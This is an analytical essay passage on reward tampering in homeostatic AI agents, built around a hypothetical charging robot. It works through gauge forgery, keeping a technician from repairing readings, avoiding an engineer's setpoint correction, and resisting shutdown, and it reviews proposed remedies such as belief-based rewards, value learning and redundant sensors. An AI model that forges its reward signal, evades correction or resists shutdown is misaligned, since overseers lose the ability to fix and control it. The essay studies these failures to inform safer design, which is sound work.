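A planning agent that does respect the limit may still cause trouble after it is satisfied. Suppose the charging robot has written 80 into its gauge and cut the wire, so its drive is zero and it has nothing more to earn. It learns that a technician will restore the true reading of 50 in ten steps' time. By the discounted formula, every later step with a drive above zero lowers the total, so the robot has a reason to keep the technician away. How strong a reason depends on what the robot can do afterwards:

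| After the technician restores the true reading | Loss, valued now (γ = 0.9) |
| --- | --- |
| the robot overwrites the gauge again one step later | 31 |
| the robot charges honestly at 10 points a step | 47 |
| the reading stays at 50 for good | 314 |

These are small amounts next to the original 900. But a satisfied robot has no other reward to pursue, so it would still prefer a gain of 31 to no gain. The robot might also keep taking precautions indefinitely, since it can never be completely certain that nobody will touch the gauge.

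One reply is that finite stakes give the robot a point at which to stop taking precautions. Once it has reduced the chance of a lasting repair to 1%, all further precautions together can reduce its expected loss by only about 3, so a precaution that would itself lose the robot 5 isn't worth taking. An agent with an unlimited amount to lose could justify almost any sacrifice to remove the same 1%.

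This reply works only if taking precautions has a downside for the robot. Normally it would, because guarding a door uses charge and a lower charge raises the drive. But this robot's gauge is stuck at 80, so it can guard the door all night without raising its drive. Tampering has removed the penalty that was supposed to limit the robot's precautions. The designer would need to penalize precautions in some way that doesn't depend on the gauge, as Metoyer did by subtracting a penalty for each press from the task reward.

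The robot's patience also matters. With γ = 0.99, it loses about 8 in discounted reward from a repair it can undo in one step, and 814 from a permanent one. A more patient robot would resist a permanent fix more strongly, but would still put up with a brief inspection.

The stakes rise again if the designer penalizes the robot for its drive at every step instead of rewarding falls in drive. A reading stuck at 50 then incurs a penalty of 900 every step, which adds up to about 3,138 in present value, compared with 314 under homeostatic reward. Candia-Rivera's formula also penalizes drive at every step, so the limit of D_0 doesn't apply to it.

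Switching off the reward during repairs, which solved the problem with the recalibrated gauge, would also remove the limit. The robot would come out of each repair with a drive of 900, having lost no reward for the increase, and could collect another 900 by overwriting the gauge again. Its incentive would change from keeping the technician out to repeatedly breaking its gauge so that the technician came back.

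## Can a design keep the stability and remove the tampering?

A design can distinguish a charged battery from a forged reading of 80 only if it includes an assumption about how the robot charges. Proposed designs differ in how much tampering they prevent and how much they make the agent's goal depend on a world model again.

### Scoring the charge instead of the reading

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) uses an example about his dogs to explain his answer to the delusion box, the device that lets an agent control its own inputs. He can't see the dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

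He proposes that an artificial agent do the same in two steps. It first learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then computes its utility from the state of that model. The designer can't know in advance what the model will look like, so they write the goal as a description, and the agent looks for something in its model that fits.

In one of his examples, the agent can directly observe a value, true or false, which holds for four steps and is then set again at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it predicts the next value correctly. If it watches the value, it always gets three of every four predictions right and gets the fourth right half the time, so it averages 0.875. If it keeps the delusion box on, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

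Hibbard shows this with two examples but does not prove it in general. He also notes an exception for fully predictable environments, where an agent that has learned an accurate model of the environment no longer needs to observe it and so has no reason to keep its sensors working.

The charging robot could work this way if its drive depended on the charge it believes it has. Suppose the robot calculates the drive for each charge level it considers possible and averages the results. Suppose also that without a gauge it stops charging 10 points too early or too late.

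| Plan, starting at 50 | Reading afterwards | True charge afterwards | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| overwrite the gauge | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| dock and charge until the gauge shows 80 | 80 | 80 | 900 |
| overwrite the gauge, then dock and guess when to stop | 80 | 70 or 90 | 800 |

Overwriting now earns nothing, and a working gauge is worth 100 points to the robot because of the averaging. If the drive used only the robot's single best guess, the last plan would also score 900, and the robot would have no reason to look after its gauge.

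The drawback is that the robot now needs a concept of its own charge, which learning can revise. Suppose the battery could hold 100 units when it was new and can now hold only 60. The old model had one concept, "charge", on a scale from 0 to 100. A better model separates the energy in the battery (50 units) from how full the battery is (83%). With a setpoint of 80, the drive is 900 if "charge" means energy and about 11 if it means fullness. Both concepts are accurate, and the original goal doesn't specify which one the designer meant.

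Everitt and colleagues describe a cruder failure. A model that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1). A retrained model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that takes the stored numbers as input would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. The third number in the robot model's internal state might track charge before retraining and motor temperature afterwards. The drive would then push the robot to heat its motors to 80 degrees.

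Everitt and colleagues show that an agent with belief-based rewards that foresees changes to its world model may try to prevent them, so that its later selves pursue the same objective. Rewards meant to prevent tampering can therefore give the agent a reason to resist learning. Making the agent plan as if its present model will always guide it removes this reason. But the reward function still has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent could exploit any error in that interpretation.

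In the short note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) answers the worry about bad models by saying that an agent with an inaccurate model will run into simpler problems first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. That's a fair reply for large errors, but it doesn't help with the worn battery, where the new model is better than the old one.

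A designer could compromise by giving the drive a small fixed model of the battery, outside the learned network. Phones similarly estimate charge by counting the current that flows in and out. Retraining the network wouldn't affect this count. But the count is also a number in memory, so a robot that can overwrite the gauge may be able to overwrite the count too.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

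The robot could also cheat by lowering its setpoint to 50. Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy, dating back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs, in which the agent judges every possible future by its current reward function. A charge of 50 is still 30 short of 80 under that function, so changing the setpoint earns 0.

Forging the reading still earns 900, because the present function takes the reading as its input. This remedy keeps all the stability of the original drive because it needs no concept of charge, but it prevents only one kind of tampering.

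It can also make the agent harder to correct. Suppose an engineer plans to raise the setpoint from 80 to 90. A robot that anticipates this will expect to charge to 90 in future. Its present function scores that as a drive of 100, so it has a reason to avoid the engineer. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls such agents realistic and finds that they resist modification. An agent that instead plans as if its reward function will never change has no reason to avoid the engineer, because its plans leave out the visit's effect on its later behaviour.

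Everitt and colleagues compare these agents in a grid world where the user wants diamonds but the initial reward function favours rocks. The agent's reward function gets corrected if it passes the user, and the agent can also change the function itself by stepping on certain tiles. They worked out the best plan for each agent:

| Agent | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| maximizes whatever reward it will receive | changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both |
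| uses its present function and anticipates changes | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| uses its present function and ignores future changes | neither avoids the user nor changes the function, and ends up collecting diamonds |

The last result assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could inspect the reward function, for example, the agent might change the function to convince them that it would cooperate.

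Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this remedy with belief-based rewards, and argue that under their assumptions the combined agent has no reason to tamper with the function or its input. They leave developing and testing practical algorithms to later work. The agent also still has the problem of the worn battery, because its rewards again depend on concepts in a learned model.

### Treating reward as evidence

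*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent that uses reward to learn what its designers want. The agent starts with a list of possible utility functions, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities when it receives a reward.

This doesn't help by itself, because the agent can forge the evidence. In their example, a chess agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1 and a one-third chance that it is worth +1. The agent can lose on purpose and rig its reward sensor to show 1. Only the second utility function gives a reward of 1 for losing, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good and values this plan at 1. The agent therefore prefers losing and cheating to an honest neutral game, which is worth 0 under either utility function.

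Everitt and Hutter therefore add a rule. For each state s that an action might lead to, the agent makes two predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that it will *see* the reward r, and C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility function gives r, according to what the agent believes now. The agent may take the action only if the two agree for every reward:

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

If the agent rigs its sensor and loses, it is certain to see a reward of 1 but believes there is only a one-third chance that losing is really worth 1, so the rule forbids this action. Losing without rigging the sensor is allowed but has an expected value of −1/3, so the agent tries not to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that under this rule, an action's value depends on the states it leads to and the agent's current beliefs about utility, not on the reward signal. The designer doesn't have to list which actions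 count as tampering.

They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations with one of four conditions of the reward sensor. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the highest reward. Under most settings, the rule limited the other agent to states where the sensor was accurate.

The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how best to ensure this. Because the utility functions score states of the world, a new world model brings back the problem that de Blanc tried to solve, which Everitt and Hutter also list as open. A designer might accept these limitations for a goal that is hard to write down. They seem harder to justify for a charging robot, whose designer already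 knows what the robot's goal should be.

Learning from people can create another problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent trying to learn its user's preferences might forcefully interrogate the user to get more information.

### Giving the robot something to lose

The remedies so far change how the agent evaluates its plans. A designer could instead make the internal variable affect what the agent's body can do, so that a false reading harms the agent. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, call a body vulnerable if its internal state affects its ability to regulate that state. A robot whose motors weaken as its charge falls is vulnerable in this sense, because low charge makes it harder to reach a charging dock.

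If such a robot forges its gauge and stops charging, it will run down. If it has 50 points of charge left and uses 10 an hour, it will last five hours. But the robot has a reason not to forge the gauge only if it foresees that it will run down and running down lowers its score.

To see the difference, suppose the robot can also earn a task reward of 100 for each hour it works. It charges at 35 points an hour, so in a 24-hour day it can work for 18 hours, charge for 6 and finish at 80. These are its total rewards for the day, without discounting:

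| Plan, starting at 50 | Drive reward only | Drive and task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| overwrite its only gauge and work until the battery is empty | 900 | 1,400 |
| leave the gauge alone and charge when necessary | 900 | 2,700 |
| overwrite only the drive's copy of the reading, and charge when necessary | 900 | 2,700 |

With only the drive reward, the robot has no reason to avoid running down, and it does run down. The task reward gives it a reason to avoid this, and so to protect the gauge it plans with, but not to protect a separate copy that feeds the drive. With discounting, the robot does better by forging that copy than by charging honestly, because it gets the 900 at once and the forged drive never rises between charges.

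Kiefer considers whether a homeostatic objective could make a system want to avoid death, assuming that its internal variables would leave their normal range before it was destroyed. That assumption fails when the system forges its readings of those variables, because the readings stay normal until it is destroyed.

Failure can still make tampering less common indirectly. If engineers keep copying the robots that last longest, robots that forge their gauges and run down will become rare, even if no robot thinks about the consequences. But this works only against tampering that shortens a robot's life, so it wouldn't remove robots that forge the drive's copy and keep charging.

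The deterrent also depends on the robot's world model. If a new theory wrongly implied that the floor coils power the motors directly, the robot would expect no harm from an empty battery. The drive would still score every reading as before, but the robot would no longer see a reason to keep its gauge accurate.

### Using several sensors

A designer could also measure charge in several ways and make the drive use the middle reading. If the robot has three gauges and forges one, the readings are 80, 50 and 50, so the drive stays at 900 and the robot gains nothing unless it forges a second gauge.

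This means a smaller penalty per forgery can deter tampering. In the original example, overwriting the gauge earned the robot 100 more than docking, so with one gauge the designer would need a penalty of more than 100 per forgery. With three gauges, a penalty of just over 50 per forgery is enough, provided it reduces something the gauges don't measure, such as task reward.

Candia-Rivera describes redundancy as a source of robustness in biology, citing repeated genetic sequences and brain regions that take on new roles after an injury. This redundancy protects against damage, but not necessarily against forgery. If each of three gauges fails independently 1% of the time, at least two fail together only about 0.03% of the time. However, a robot that has learned to forge one gauge may be able to forge the others the same way, and if all three store their readings in the same memory, one action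 may forge them all. Everitt and colleagues discuss a related idea, isolating or encrypting the reward process, but don't expect it to keep working as agents become more capable.

Redundant sensors don't have to use the learned world model, but the rule for combining them still contains assumptions. One gauge might estimate charge from voltage, another from electrical resistance, and a third from the total current that has flowed in and out. If engineers install a different type of battery, the first two may be wrong in the same direction and outvote the third. A fixed rule won't adjust to the new battery. If the designer lets the robot learn a new rule, the robot's model again affects what earns reward.

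None of these designs keeps all the stability while removing all the tampering. For a simple variable such as charge, the most promising option is probably to score an estimate from a small battery model that engineers maintain, with several sensors to check it. The robot could then replace its theories about docks without changing what the drive means. The engineers would still have to update the battery model when the hardware changed and keep the robot from altering it.

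### Staying alive and staying switched on

Even if a designer gives the robot a stable drive that it never tampers with, the drive is still about the robot's own battery charge. It gives the robot no reason to care about anyone else, and it could make the robot take electricity that another robot needs.

The robot doesn't always have a reason to resist being switched off. If it is already at its setpoint, it has no more reward to gain, so it loses nothing when someone turns it off. A robot at 50 would lose the 900 in reward it could have earned by charging.

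The task reward changes this, because the robot now loses a reward of 100 for every working hour it spends switched off. The same reward also gave the vulnerable robot a reason to keep its gauge accurate. Vulnerability can prevent tampering only if the robot values staying in operation, and a robot that values this has a reason to resist shutdown. This may be the most serious objection to using vulnerability as a safeguard.

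### Can vulnerability lead to care?

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, think that vulnerable machines could come to care about others. They start with an agent that is part of the world it acts in and will eventually stop working unless it looks after itself. To survive for long in an unpredictable world, such an agent should keep its options open. They measure this with empowerment, the amount of influence that an agent's actions have over its future states. One way to write it, which Kiefer also uses, is the information that actions A carry about later states S:

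I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) measures how varied the later states are, and H(S | A) measures how uncertain they remain once you know the action. If a robot has four equally likely actions that reliably take it to four different rooms, its empowerment is 2 bits. If its battery is empty, every action leaves it where it is and its empowerment is 0.

Other agents matter because they can increase or reduce these options. Two robots that share tools and information can do more than either could alone, so each has a reason to keep the other working. Christov-Moore and colleagues go further and argue that a vulnerable agent has no sharp boundary between itself and its surroundings. If it can predict others and coordinate with them, it may come to treat them as part of itself and protect their options as it protects its own. They also expect such an agent to be cautious about irreversible actions.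 For example, it should be more careful about smashing a glass jar than about taking off the lid, which is easy to undo.

One problem is that this argument makes care depend on usefulness. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention eldercare as a job for such machines, but a frail person may do little to increase a robot's options and may take up much of its time. A person who can switch the robot off threatens its options. Caution about irreversible actions might not stop the robot from destroying the off switch. Doing so is irreversible, but it prevents an outcome in which the robot has no options at all.

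Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that a machine with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They argue that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may be easier to correct because they share some of our priorities. They don't offer an experiment that tests either claim.

### Sharing food in a simulation

Yoshida and Man tested whether agents that regulate their own needs will help each other. Their simplest simulation is based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. The Possessor can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass the food, which restores the Partner's. If either agent's energy stays low for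 ten steps in a row, the episode ends for both.

The researchers trained Possessors under four conditions:

| Condition | Does the Possessor see the Partner's energy? | Is the Partner's need part of the Possessor's drive? | Did it learn to share? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | no | no | no |
| cognitive empathy | yes | no | no |
| affective empathy | no | yes | yes |
| full empathy | yes | yes | yes |

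Where the agents' needs were linked, the Possessor's drive was

D = D_possessor + 0.5 · D_partner

In this simulation, low energy adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive. If a Possessor with high energy passes the food, it has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. Restoring a Partner with low energy reduces the Possessor's drive by half of 2.94, or 1.47, if the two drives are linked, and doesn't change it if they aren't. So a Possessor that can see its Partner's hunger, but whose drive isn't linked to it, does better to keep eating.

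Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two larger simulations. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a corridor to a trapped Partner. In the other, both agents moved freely, but either could have an accident that left it unable to move until its partner fed it. Even when both agents might need rescuing, they didn't learn to help each other unless their drives were linked.

So vulnerability and a need for help aren't enough to produce care in agents with this kind of reward. But the result doesn't show whether the argument from empowerment is right, because these agents weren't trying to keep their options open. Their reward was the fall in drive, so an agent already at its setpoint had nothing to gain from a longer episode and lost no reward by letting its partner die, which ended the episode for both. An agent that valued its future options might have behaved differently.

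Christov-Moore and colleagues cite this result in support of extending an agent's sense of self to include others. They also describe an "agent and pet" experiment, in which an agent that maximizes the variety of its future actions and states gave up some of its own freedom so that its pet could move around more. The agent had no explicit goal of helping, but the effect appeared when the variety it maximized included the pet's states, so the designers had again built the other's interests into the agent's objective. Having more freedom to move is also not the same as being well.

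If designers have to add the other's need to the drive, the agent needs some way to measure that need. Yoshida and Man also studied this, giving each agent an "emotional expression", a list of five numbers computed from its energy. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its expressions, then used what it had learned to estimate the Partner's energy. In the corridor, agents with linked drives kept themselves and the Partner alive for about 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average, compared with about 350 for agents that only observed the Partner.

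This worked because both agents turned energy into expressions in exactly the same way, which a robot and a person don't. The robot would need a learned model of people to tell what someone needs, so this part of its drive would depend on its world model, which is what goals about internal signals were meant to avoid. Linked drives also give the robot another reading it can falsify. If it judges a person's distress from their face, it could reduce its own drive by making the person smile, even if the person feels no better.

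### Does real motivation need a living body?

Kiefer, who is also one of Christov-Moore's co-authors, thinks that simulated agents of this kind lack something more basic. By "deep alignment" Kiefer means a likeness between the motivational structure of people and machines, as opposed to good behaviour on the surface. The argument is roughly this:

1. Living things tend to increase entropy, a measure of disorder or variety, within the limits set by their bodies.
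2. In a living thing, random physical changes inside the body help to produce its beliefs and desires, so that even its basic drives can change.
3. A digital computer suppresses such changes, because its program works only if each component stays reliably in the intended state.
4. A simulated agent therefore has no source of motivation beyond its program, and if it finds a way to increase its programmed reward by cheating, it has no grounds for refusing.

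On this view, a machine would need hardware whose physical fluctuations are part of its thinking. Kiefer expects such a machine to be curious and open to changing its goals, and so less likely to fix on a single reward. Kiefer also argues that each organism's effort to keep its form is only one temporary expression of a more general tendency towards change, so self-preservation isn't the deepest drive of living things.

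Kiefer reports no experiments to support the argument, and Olds and Milner's rats are strong evidence against relying on it for safety. The rats had living brains of exactly the kind Kiefer describes, and they still neglected food for the electric current. Kiefer treats addiction in people as a pathology and claims only that this kind of motivation rules out short-sighted reward hacking "as a rule". A designer who needs a robot to leave its gauge alone would want a stronger guarantee.

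Shared physics also would not give a machine values that people would recognize. Kiefer concedes that plankton are deeply aligned with human beings on this account, and that agreement on particular goals also depends on factors such as culture and learning history. Kiefer recommends great caution about creating complex artificial life at all.
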